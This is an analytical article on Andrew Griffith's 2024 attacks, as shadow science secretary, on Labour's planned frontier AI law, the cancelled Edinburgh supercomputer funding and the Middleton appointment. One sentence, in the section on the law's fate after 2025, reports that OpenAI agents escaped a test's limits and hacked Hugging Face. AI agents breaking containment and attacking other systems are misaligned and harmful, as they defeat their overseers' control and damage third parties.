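# Andrew Griffith's criticism of Labour's AI and technology policy as shadow science secretary, July to November 2024

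## Griffith's role in opposition and the record of what he said

Andrew Griffith was the Conservative opposition's shadow science secretary from 8 July to 5 November 2024, the first four months of Keir Starmer's Labour government, which was elected on 4 July. He argued that Labour was harming economic growth by planning a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, cancelling £1.3 billion of public computing projects, and talking of new taxes and online rules. He set out the whole argument only once, in an article in August. The rest of the record is small, consisting of a few press statements, one long Commons speech, two short exchanges at question time and a run of written questions. A good part of it concerns the hiring of a civil servant.

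Griffith joined the broadcaster Sky as a financial analyst in 1999, rose to chief financial officer by 2008, and left in 2019 to advise Boris Johnson in Downing Street. He has been MP for Arundel and South Downs since December 2019. His official biography, *Andrew Griffith MP*, records two Treasury posts in 2022 and 2023, then eight months as minister of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), from 13 November 2023 to 5 July 2024. Three days later he became shadow science secretary, the opposition's spokesman shadowing the Secretary of State at DSIT, so he was criticising a department he had just helped to run. He went on to shadow the business department from 5 November 2024 and has been shadow chancellor since 31 August 2026.

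Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in February 2023, and it lasted until July 2026. In the summer of 2024, Peter Kyle headed the department, a Labour MP who had shadowed it before the election.

The dispute over AI policy concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. In November 2023 Sunak's government hosted the first international summit on the safety of such models, at Bletchley Park, and it set up the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests them (the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025). Griffith had defended that work as a minister. On 22 May 2024 he cited Bletchley as part of Britain's leadership in tackling the risks of AI, according to Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2024), a transcript of Commons proceedings. Labour wanted to add legal duties, and the King's Speech of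 17 July 2024, which announced the new government's legislative programme, promised requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

### The statements in order

Griffith had few chances to speak in the Commons. MPs were away throughout August and from mid-September to early October, while the Conservatives were choosing a successor to Sunak, their caretaker leader.

| Date in 2024 | Form | Subject |
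|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Three written questions | An AI law; talks with the EU and the US on AI regulation |
| 25 July | One written question | Whether the government would publish an AI strategy |
| 26 July | Five written questions and a letter | The appointment of Emily Middleton at DSIT |
| Early August | Press statements and a post on X | The cancelled computing projects |
| 21 August | Signed article | Computing, AI regulation, taxes, online rules |
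| 2 September | Commons speech | Public-service technology, Middleton, the cancelled supercomputer |
| 12 September | Four written questions | Talks with the EU and the US again; consumer AI tools; Middleton |
| 29 September to 2 October | Panel at the Conservative conference | Research funding |
| 16 October | Two questions in the Commons | Middleton |

MPs can submit written questions, which ministers must answer in writing. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Griffith*, an archive of his questions and the replies, lists twenty to DSIT from 22 to 26 July, at least twelve from 12 September and three from 7 October. Of these thirty-five, seven were about AI and six about the Middleton appointment. The others ranged from space flight and CERN membership to the number of diversity officers in the department.

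Five of Griffith's seven AI questions were about regulation. On 22 July he asked whether Kyle had talked to Cabinet colleagues about the merits of an AI law, whether Kyle had discussed the EU AI Act (the European regulation that sets duties for AI systems by level of risk) with European counterparts, and what he had discussed with his American counterpart. According to Beyond the Vote, the government replied that the law would put "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" and that it would consult the public before introducing the law. In September Griffith repeated the European and American questions, asking about the weeks since 25 July, and learned only that DSIT was still developing its approach.

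These questions show that he was following the planned law from its first week, but they are all neutrally worded, so they don't show what he thought of it.

Griffith's press statements criticised Labour over technology funding. In early August DSIT confirmed that it would not go ahead with £800 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh and £500 million for a pool of computing power for AI researchers. Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut* quotes Griffith calling this "a terrible blow to the UK tech sector". In a post on X, which The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reprinted, he accused Labour of "lower ambitions" for the sector and of trying to blame its predecessors. He also said that officials had told ministers before the election to expect an underspend in DSIT's budget. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn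 UK tech and AI plans* also reported this remark. He does not mention AI regulation in any of these reports.

On 21 August, ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative activists, published Griffith's *Technology will save us, but only if Labour lets it* (2024). It is the only item in this record in which he argued against the planned AI law in his own words, calling it an imitation of the EU's approach that would drive companies abroad. The law was not his main complaint, however. He gave it two of the article's fifteen paragraphs, plus another on how large the British AI market could become, and used the phrase "greatest self-harm" for the cancelled computing projects. The closing paragraphs are about online speech after that summer's riots.

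The autumn added little to the record. *IfG at the Conservative Party Conference 2024* (Institute for Government, 2024) lists Griffith on a panel about the last government's "unsung industrial strategy". According to Tooze's *Imperial panel discusses future research policy at Conservative Party conference*, he wanted funding for both specific missions and fundamental research, and said that "moonshots", bold programmes aimed at research breakthroughs, must continue even with public finances tight. Tooze's account doesn't mention AI regulation, but it is only a few paragraphs long and may omit a good deal.

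### The debate of 2 September

Griffith's best opportunity to attack the AI law in person came on the first day after the summer recess, when Kyle opened a Commons debate on technology in public services. The transcript, Streetguide's *Technology in Public Services* (2024), records Kyle mentioning the law twice. Answering an intervention about guard rails for companies, he said the government was "setting statutory obligations on people at the pioneering side of AI". In the last minutes of his speech, he promised "binding regulations on the handful of companies" building the most powerful systems. The Deputy Speaker called Griffith next.

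Griffith spoke at length but did not mention a law on AI developers, though twelve days earlier he had told ConservativeHome's readers that such rules would chill the industry. The subject of the debate may partly explain this, since such a law is only loosely connected with hospitals and passports, and he may have come with a prepared text. But he strayed from the subject elsewhere. He devoted roughly a quarter of his words to the Middleton appointment and rather more to the Edinburgh supercomputer, where he and Kyle argued about whether the Conservatives had ever funded it.

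Max Wilkinson, a Liberal Democrat, complained about the Middleton passage. He said he had "turned up here to listen to a debate about tech and public services" and wondered whether Griffith had any opinions on that. Griffith replied that the government could deliver change only through professional civil servants, so their morale mattered. Within a minute, a Labour MP had reminded him that a former Conservative prime minister used to call the civil service "the blob", and Griffith had conceded that the discussion had "strayed some way" from its topic.

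On public services, Griffith's position was close to the government's. He congratulated Kyle on a speech with "much in it to commend" and agreed that technology could raise productivity in the public sector, which he put at about a fifth of national output. His examples were more Conservative than Kyle's: driverless trains to weaken the unions, farm robots to replace migrant labour, and "smart" prisons. He also claimed credit for the previous Conservative government's spending on AI in the health service and for passports that now arrive within three weeks. He ended by saying that where ministers were bold enough to get better results at a lower cost to the taxpayer, "they can count on our full support", and he promised to help "this progressive Secretary of State" face down the "union luddites" in the Labour party.

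In the August article, Griffith had cast the government as the luddite. The change of target makes sense if he was making two separate arguments, one for the state buying and using technology and another against the state regulating and taxing it. It also shows that he did not oppose all of Labour's technology policy. On the use of AI in hospitals and offices, the two front benches mostly disagreed about cost, the unions and who deserved the credit.

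### The Middleton appointment

Emily Middleton had been a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy. From January to July 2024 she worked in Kyle's office on secondment to the Labour party, while the firm kept paying her. The BBC's *Labour under fire over second top civil service job* reported that this counted as a donation in kind of more than £65,000. Soon after the election, DSIT made her director general for digital centre design, one rank below the department's most senior official, to plan a new central unit for digital government.

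Civil servants normally get their posts through open competition. According to a letter from the Civil Service Commission (2024), which regulates recruitment, the rules allow exceptions for temporary appointments, and departments can approve these themselves for grades below the second senior pay band. A director general ranks higher, so DSIT needed and received the Commission's consent. Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* reproduces the government's reasons, which were that the need was immediate and the job required specialist skills.

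On 26 July Griffith submitted his five written questions and wrote to Simon Case, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service. In the letter, which he posted on X in August, he said the case appeared to set a "new and clear precedent" of a minister directly appointing someone whose employer had recently given a large political donation. In the September debate he asked whether Kyle had told his permanent secretary and the Commission about the money, why Kyle had not stepped back from the decision, and whether the independent adviser on ministers' interests should investigate.

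Griffith was careless about the source of a donation. In the Commons he spoke of "the £66,000-donating, Labour-supporting Emily Middleton", but her employer had made the donation, as he had correctly said in his letter to Case.

Griffith had a better case on disclosure. DSIT released the paperwork on 24 September, after a freedom of information request, in *Correspondence about the appointment of Emily Middleton*. Steerpike, the Spectator's political gossip column, relayed Politico's finding that neither Middleton's Labour links nor the donation appeared on the request forms. But the Commission had already told the BBC that it would not have taken a donation into account, because checks on propriety were the department's job. The government also said, in an answer of 19 September reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* (2024), that Kyle had listed the secondment in the register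 of MPs' interests in January and again in April, and that the Commission had received Middleton's full employment history. The government did not say whether Kyle had told his permanent secretary about the donation or had considered standing aside, though the question had asked about both. It said only that the department had managed conflicts of interest "in line with usual practice".

The Civil Service Commission reviewed the use of exceptions that summer and said in its annual report that it was "largely satisfied" with how departments had behaved. The review covered only the lower grades at which departments approve their own exceptions, so it doesn't settle the Middleton case. For senior posts, the Commission looked at its own procedures, and it now publishes a list of the exceptions it grants.

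Griffith raised the matter again on 16 October, when DSIT ministers answered questions in the Commons. Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2024) records both of his questions. He first asked whether Kyle had "fully disclosed" the Labour links and the donation to the Commission. Kyle replied that Labour had declared every donation appropriately, and that his party attracted talent to government, "whereas when the Conservatives see talent, they libel it". Griffith then said the form proved Kyle had failed to mention conflicts of interest, as the ministerial code required, and asked whether he would refer himself to the adviser on standards. Kyle repeated the line about libel and added that the taxpayer had been left with the bill.

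The jibe was probably about Michelle Donelan, the Conservative science secretary under whom Griffith had served. According to Today in the Markets, she had retracted claims about two academics at a cost to the taxpayer of £15,000. The jibe did not answer either of Griffith's questions, but he had also claimed more in the second than he had shown. The passages of the code that the BBC quoted make each minister personally responsible for avoiding conflicts of interest, with advice from the permanent secretary, but contain no rule about what a department must write on a form to the Commission.

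Middleton stayed in government. Her official biography, *Emily Middleton*, now lists her as interim director general for digital transformation in the department that took over her part of DSIT's work.

Griffith's deputy, Saqib Bhatti, also questioned ministers on 16 October, according to the weekly bulletin of the all-party group on universities (APPUG, 2024). Minutes after Griffith spoke, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, again told the House that the government would introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI systems. Parallel Parliament's *Hospitality Sector* (2025), a page that collects Griffith's Commons exchanges with the department, includes only those of 2 September and 16 October from his time as shadow science secretary, and he did not challenge the planned AI law in either.

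## The planned law on frontier AI developers

Labour's election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", in place of the voluntary promises companies had made under Sunak. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills did not include one on AI, although the press had expected it.

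In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond found no details of the new requirements in the speech or its briefing notes. The best indication they found was from February 2024, when Kyle, then in opposition, described a statutory code for AI companies. Companies would have to tell the government when they planned systems above a certain level of capability, run safety tests under independent oversight, and share the test data.

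Kyle added detail on 26 July in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Most of it was about growth, but he also said the law would apply to a small number of developers, "with a focus on the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". It would create no new rules for people and businesses using AI, and would give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in statute. A consultation would follow "shortly".

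Griffith had little more information than this when he attacked the plan in August. Kyle had not said which models would count as the most powerful, what exactly their developers would have to do, or what would happen if they refused.

### Griffith's argument

In his ConservativeHome article, Griffith accused Labour of emulating "the widely discredited EU approach", which he said would bring Britain nothing "except maybe currying favour in Brussels". He said that approach lacked "evidence-based risk classifications" and so had cast "a trawler-sized regulatory net" over the most promising technologies. He also warned that premature regulation would "chill development and drive AI firms and executives to other countries". He argued that this mattered little to EU members, because they had no AI sectors of their own, but a great deal to Britain, which had the third-largest AI industry in the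 world and a market that could pass £1 trillion by 2035.

A broad, early law does more damage in a country with more AI companies, so Griffith's argument holds if the British plan was as broad as the European law he disliked. He offered no evidence that it was, and he did not mention Kyle's promise to leave users of AI alone.

Griffith had already obtained the government's answer through his written questions in July. On the EU AI Act, Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the King's Speech had committed ministers to "a targeted approach" and that they saw a need to discuss "our respective approaches" with the EU. The reply about the United States, in the archive kept by Beyond the Vote, is much the same apart from the country. Neither reply revealed whether Kyle had talked to anyone, and Griffith could fairly have complained about that. But nothing in the replies suggests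 that Labour meant to adopt the EU's rules, and "respective approaches" implies, if anything, two different ones.

### How close the plan came to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers companies that build, sell or use AI across the economy. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and lighter disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots. Most other uses carry few or no duties. Deniston and colleagues called the Act's scope "far broader" than that of Labour's plan.

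The Act does sort AI by risk, so Griffith was wrong if he meant that it had no risk classes. He may have meant that the classes lacked evidence. That complaint is more defensible, because legislators drew up the high-risk list largely by field of use, and one can argue about how much proof of harm supported each entry. He didn't name an entry he thought mistaken. Either way, the complaint doesn't apply to Britain, because Labour was not proposing a list of uses.

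The two are most alike in the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Kyle had sketched similar requirements in February 2024. The supervising bodies are also alike. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the British institute and the European AI Office, which oversees that chapter, as having "overlapping mandates".

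| | Labour's plan as of August 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | A small number of developers | Companies building, selling or using AI, plus developers of general-purpose models |
| What triggers them | The power of the model, with no threshold given | The risk of the use; for the strictest general-purpose duties, the model's capabilities or training computation |
| Main duties | Undecided; Kyle had earlier suggested notice, supervised tests and shared data | Risk management and human oversight for high-risk uses; testing and incident reports for the most powerful models |
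| Public body | AI Safety Institute, with a new legal basis | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| Progress | No draft and no consultation | In force from 1 August 2024, with duties phased in from February 2025 |

Griffith could reasonably have argued that Labour was borrowing one chapter of the European law. But that chapter applies only to makers of general-purpose models, and its strictest duties to only a few of them, so the trawler's net is a poor description of it. He did not ask Kyle the more awkward question of how the law would define "the most powerful" models. Training computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, and a threshold fixed in law becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less computation.

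### The companies and the trillion pounds

Griffith named Quantexa, Wayve, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all operated in Britain, to show what the country had to lose. Quantexa sells data-analysis software and Wayve develops driverless-car technology. Neither makes general-purpose frontier models, so the law as Kyle described it would probably not have applied to them. It would presumably have applied to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but OpenAI is an American company and DeepMind has an American owner.

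Labour never settled whether the law's duties would apply to models developed in Britain or to models sold there. If they covered development, such companies could avoid them by doing the work elsewhere, as Griffith feared. If they covered sales, a company that moved its staff to California would still have to comply or stop selling in Britain. Britain could then lose access to the product, a risk that Griffith did not mention but Labour ministers later took up.

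Griffith's claim that EU member states have "no indigenous AI sectors of their own" is false. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, was already releasing its own large language models when he wrote. He could have made his argument by saying only that Britain's sector was bigger than that of any EU member.

The £1 trillion figure is also wrong, though the mistake looks like a slip. In a written statement of 6 February 2024, when Griffith was a minister in her department, Donelan (2024) said the British AI market would grow to "over $1 trillion (USD) by 2035". At the August 2024 exchange rate of about $1.30 to the pound, that was roughly £770 billion, so Griffith's figure was about 30 per cent too high. Donelan gave no source for her forecast.

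Even in the right currency, the figure does little to support Griffith's argument. He called it "much-needed economic growth", but market size measures sales, some of which replace spending on other things. Kyle's July statement instead cited an International Monetary Fund estimate of productivity gains of up to 1.5 per cent a year, with a warning that they might come gradually. Donelan also did not make the trillion dollars conditional on the absence of a law. In the same statement, she set out early thinking on binding requirements for developers and warned that legislating too soon "could stifle innovation".

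### Uncertainty and early rules

Griffith mentioned the chilling effect in a single sentence and did not explain how it would work. The most plausible mechanism is uncertainty. A company choosing where to open a laboratory wants to know the rules for years ahead. If the government announces a law without a draft, the company has reason to worry but cannot prepare. A speaker made this complaint in a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, saying that the government had left companies "in a state of flux" while they had to get ready for "potentially heavy-handed measures" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

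The same speaker thought it would be unwise to give AI companies free rein. The objection was to the delay, which ministers could have ended either by passing a clear law or by dropping the idea. Kyle had argued from the start that a law would give companies certainty, saying in July 2024 that legislation would support growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty for AI developers, strengthening public trust, and boosting business confidence". Some Conservatives agreed that rules could help business. *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation* (Hogg, 2025) reported that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, said in May 2025 that having to choose between the two was "complete nonsense". Holmes argued that rules of the right size were good for innovators and investors too.

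Kyle's answer was good only if the rules came soon. They did not, and the industry was left with the uncertainty they were supposed to end. That supports a version of Griffith's case, but he had attacked the law, while the fault lies with the promise and the delay.

His argument that early rules risk going out of date was stronger, and the EU's experience supports it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2023 the EU "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative models, in the words of CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By November 2025 the EU was planning to postpone key provisions. Williams (2025), in *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns*, found that business leaders criticised the delay too, because it left them unsure what to comply with and when. The postponement became law in July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems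 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). eTrade for all, a website on digital trade, saw a 16-month delay as a sign of a gap between "regulatory ambition and regulatory capacity".

Griffith could reasonably claim some credit for this. He had called the European approach discredited within weeks of the Act entering into force, and two years later the EU decided that a large part of it wasn't ready. But the postponed duties belong to the broad part of the Act that regulates AI use by use, which Labour had not proposed to copy. Labour's plan resembled the Act's framework for scrutinising the most powerful systems, which the EU kept, as Jordamøn (2026) pointed out in *LLMs on Lockdown* when the change was agreed in May.

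### From "shortly" to December 2026

The consultation that Kyle had promised "shortly" did not appear in 2024 or the first half of 2025. On 25 June 2025 Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked in the Commons why reports now put it as late as summer 2026. The shadow chancellor had walked in to cheers during her question, and the minister said he had not heard it and would write to her, according to the transcript at Westminster Brief.

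By the spring of 2026 ministers had stopped mentioning the law. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied for DSIT that the government wanted to regulate nearly all AI "at the point of use", and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models in collaboration with their makers (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not mention a law on frontier developers.

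An accident revived the subject that July, when several of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan, now minister for AI in Andy Burnham's new government. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements. By then Griffith's word "premature" was harder to apply, because the law's supporters, who in 2024 had talked mainly about future systems, could now point to an incident.

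The government's replies that autumn are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Yet at Labour's conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. In Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by the owners, but that does not amount to a ban. On 12 October,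 Narayan promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

The government next turned to a different bill. On 19 October it tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had still to debate, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government presented the clause as a way to learn from AI security incidents and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, that it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. On Smith's account, the bill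 could cover developers indirectly. If an energy company used an AI model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. If Smith was right, this was the closest Labour had come to the duties it promised in 2024, though the bill was written for the security of essential services.

Burnham accepted that the bill did not fully deal with AI. On 30 November, he indicated to a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hoped to get them agreed at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he allowed that some safeguards might have to start earlier. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had no timetable for an AI bill. Nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech, the government had not introduced one, and the consultation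 on it appears never to have opened.

A week later Labour's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further than the prime minister and argued against the law itself. He told the BBC on 6 December that Britain would be worse off if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, added that officials feared the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator. Reynolds also thought Britain would need frontier models to deal with the security risks they create, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

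This was close to Griffith's conclusion, but the reasoning was different. Griffith had expected a law to drive companies out of a country with a strong AI industry. Reynolds instead saw Britain as a customer with little power to set terms, since the leading models come from the United States and China. Byrne, a member of Reynolds's party, disagreed and maintained that Parliament could still set the conditions for AI sold in Britain.

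### Evidence on the chilling effect

Labour never passed the law, so Griffith's prediction was not tested in Britain. Reynolds's warning is also a forecast, and it gives the government an excuse for not keeping a promise, so it doesn't confirm Griffith's prediction.

The closest thing to a measurement is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, 11 per cent of them reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 per cent in Britain. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused most of the regulatory delays, and Britain has kept its own version of that law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI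 Act had delayed any releases.

Regulation can therefore keep models out of a country, which gives some support to Griffith's general instinct and rather more to Reynolds's. This doesn't show that a law on frontier developers would keep them out, though the study can't rule that out either. It ends in May 2026, three months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it counts late releases, whereas Griffith was worried about companies and executives leaving.

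California may be a better test, because its law is much closer to Labour's plan than most of the EU's is. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect there on 1 January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state, so if they left Britain to escape a frontier AI law, they would still face one at home.

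## The growth argument: cancelled computing projects, taxes and online rules

Griffith thought a law would drive AI companies away, but he was angrier about the loss of public computing power. Labour had withdrawn £1.3 billion of funding. Of this, £800 million would have paid for an exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh, which could do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Scientists use such machines mostly to simulate things like the climate, new drugs or aircraft engines. The other £500 million would have expanded the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for AI researchers.

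The AI researchers still had a separate £300 million for their pool, which DSIT had already distributed, according to The Independent. Edinburgh was worse off because the university had spent £31 million on a new wing for the supercomputer, which it had expected to start installing in 2025. The trade body techUK told the BBC that Britain would lose out to other countries unless ministers quickly made new proposals.

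### The case for the computers

In his August article, Griffith quoted Ottoline Leyser, then head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money. She had called the new machine "critical to unlocking advances in research and innovation". An independent review led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, had recommended building it. In the Commons, Griffith said that other modern states were "busily investing in exactly this sort of facility".

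Griffith was right about the competition. *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the current national supercomputer, ARCHER2, was the 22nd fastest in the world when it opened in 2021 and has since fallen to 88th. The United States and China already had exascale machines by 2023. But Griffith's party was in office for most of the period from 2020 to 2025. The report also found that reviews had been calling for a big increase in computing power since 2020, and that no government funded one until 2025.

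The growth the computers would have brought is harder to estimate. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reported a government-commissioned estimate of six pounds in benefits for every pound of public spending on AI computing. Such estimates average across a whole programme, and the auditors warned that the benefits of any single research facility are particularly hard to value in money. The largest machine may also not be the best value. John Womersley, an adviser to Edinburgh and former head of a research council, told Times Higher Education that ten times as many problems need a tenth of the cancelled computer's power as need all of it. He thought its loss would hold back cutting-edge research, but also warned against putting too much money into "peak computing".

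Griffith exaggerated when he claimed that Labour was condemning "the whole UK economy" to the equivalent of slow broadband. Salmon also described a study by the consultants Technopolis, which estimated that national facilities meet only about 15 per cent of British demand for advanced computing. Companies use commercial cloud services heavily, so the cancellation mainly affected academics.

His comparison with the health service was arithmetically correct. When he wrote, NHS England had a day-to-day budget of about £165 billion for 2024-25, or £1.36 billion every three days. The October Budget put the figure at about £181 billion, or nearly £1.5 billion every three days. But the size of the NHS has no bearing on whether DSIT could afford the projects. A more useful comparison is with UKRI, which spent £1.17 billion on all research infrastructure in 2024-25, less than the two computing projects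 would have cost together.

### Whether the money existed

Kyle denied cancelling anything. In the 2 September debate, recorded by Streetguide, he said he could not cut "something that did not exist in the first place", because Sunak and his chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had announced the schemes without allocating "a single penny".

Griffith then called the Edinburgh computer "fully costed". When Kyle asked whether it was also fully funded, Griffith said yes. He said UKRI would have paid, since it received nearly £9 billion a year and the Conservative manifesto promised it more. Donelan had also told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the project was a priority. Kyle objected that Hunt's Budget promise had depended on winning an election with a manifesto nobody had yet written. Griffith replied that governments also make "forward-looking commitments and declarations of intent", and that a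 government of any party would have delivered this one.

They were using "funded" in different senses. A minister can announce a project and officials can work out its cost, but the department has no money for it until the Treasury allocates some. Nobody disputed that the Conservatives had announced both schemes.

Griffith was probably right about the costing. Ian Chapman, who became head of UKRI in August 2025, after these events, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that UKRI had written a business case for a new national supercomputer, but there "just was not enough fiscal headroom". The auditors also described a proposal that DSIT and UKRI had developed and then cancelled in 2024 because of "short-term affordability challenges". Kyle therefore went too far on 5 November 2024 when he told a Lords committee that the £1.3 billion was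 "unfunded, uncosted" and that the exascale programme had not existed.

Kyle was right that the funding had not been allocated. He told that session of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024) that nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" that confirmed it. Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* reported that the 2023 Budget had allocated £800 million to Edinburgh, but Griffith's own statements suggest otherwise. In August he described the £1.3 billion as a plan for "the next spending review period", and in September he conceded that the spending review "had not fully happened". The Treasury uses spending reviews to set departments' budgets for several years ahead, so DSIT did not yet have a budget for most of the years in question.

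Donelan's letter does not necessarily contradict this. Griffith cited it as proof that the computer was a priority, but a minister can tell UKRI that something is a priority without providing extra money.

UKRI could have paid the £1.3 billion if ministers had been willing to take it from other research. Over five years, it comes to £260 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the income Griffith mentioned. But the National Audit Office found that from November 2023, the month Griffith became science minister, UKRI expected to exceed its budget and stopped infrastructure projects from bringing spending forward. The manifesto's promise of 10 per cent more for public research over the Parliament would not have helped much either. If that was a cash figure, inflation of 2 per cent a year would have used it up.

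Griffith also cited the underspend that officials had forecast for DSIT in 2024-25. Money left over in one year does not pay for a computer whose costs are spread over several years. An underspend can even result from a tight budget, as it did in UKRI's main infrastructure fund. The fund spent £81 million less than planned over two years because some projects were running late and others could not use the money during the freeze.

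The £31 million already spent came from the university. Griffith argued that Edinburgh would not have been so committed unless the project was secure. Womersley gave an account less flattering to the Conservatives, saying that people there knew the project "wasn't nailed down" but believed it would probably go ahead.

Kyle told the Lords he could take the money from the rest of his budget, carry on with "smoke and mirrors", or look for more money when there was none. The first option would have been painful but possible, and it was roughly what Griffith said UKRI would have done. Dropping the projects was therefore Labour's decision, even though the Conservatives had not funded them.

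### What happened to the projects

The argument continued after Griffith left the job. On 14 May 2025 his successor, Alan Mak, told the Commons that the Edinburgh computer had been "fully funded by the Conservatives", according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). Kyle again said the funding had never existed, as Holyrood's *Funding for Edinburgh’s supercomputer ‘never existed’, says technology secretary* reported.

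A month later the government funded both schemes in a slightly different form. The UK Government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* announced the Edinburgh funding in the 2025 Spending Review, along with £1 billion to increase public AI computing power twentyfold.

| | Plan dropped in 2024 | Plan funded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh computer | £800 million | Up to £750 million, including five years of running costs |
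| Speed | Exascale | Exascale only in the best case, according to the National Audit Office |
| Timing | Installation to begin in 2025 | Open to researchers in early 2028 |
| AI Research Resource | £500 million extra | More than £1 billion extra |
| Allocated by the Treasury | No | Yes |

The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, is more optimistic about the speed. In *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), it promised full exascale speed, about fifty times that of ARCHER2. Because UKRI had not yet bought the hardware, Chapman would tell MPs only that the machine would be among the world's fifty fastest. If the auditors are right to be cautious, the Conservatives' £800 million may have been too little for a true exascale computer, though the two budgets may not cover the same things.

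Building work began in June 2026, and the steel frame was complete by September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). UKRI started the procurement at the end of July and expects to name a supplier in early 2027. It also decided that ARCHER2 would close in November 2026, more than a year before the replacement opens. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called that decision inexplicable in the centre's autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026). Chapman told the Public Accounts Committee that smaller machines would fill the gap and that users would have more computing power from November than before.

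Edinburgh's earlier investment was still useful. The university had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection at the site, and the auditors concluded that the new computer could not start running as early as 2027 without it. The AI Research Resource has also done well. Its first two machines, at Cambridge and Bristol, had served 414 projects from 43 universities when consultants evaluated them, though the consultants saw signs that demand was starting to reach the limits of capacity.

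Labour's decision to pay for both schemes suggests that Griffith was right about their value, and the delay of perhaps two to three years at Edinburgh did real harm. It is less clear that the Conservatives would have avoided the delay, since they too would have needed a spending review to find the money.

### Taxes

In August, Griffith criticised tax changes that Labour had not yet made. He objected to Treasury briefings against research tax credits, attacks on "internationally domiciled" investors (people who live in Britain but have their permanent home elsewhere for tax purposes), and a possible rise in capital gains tax.

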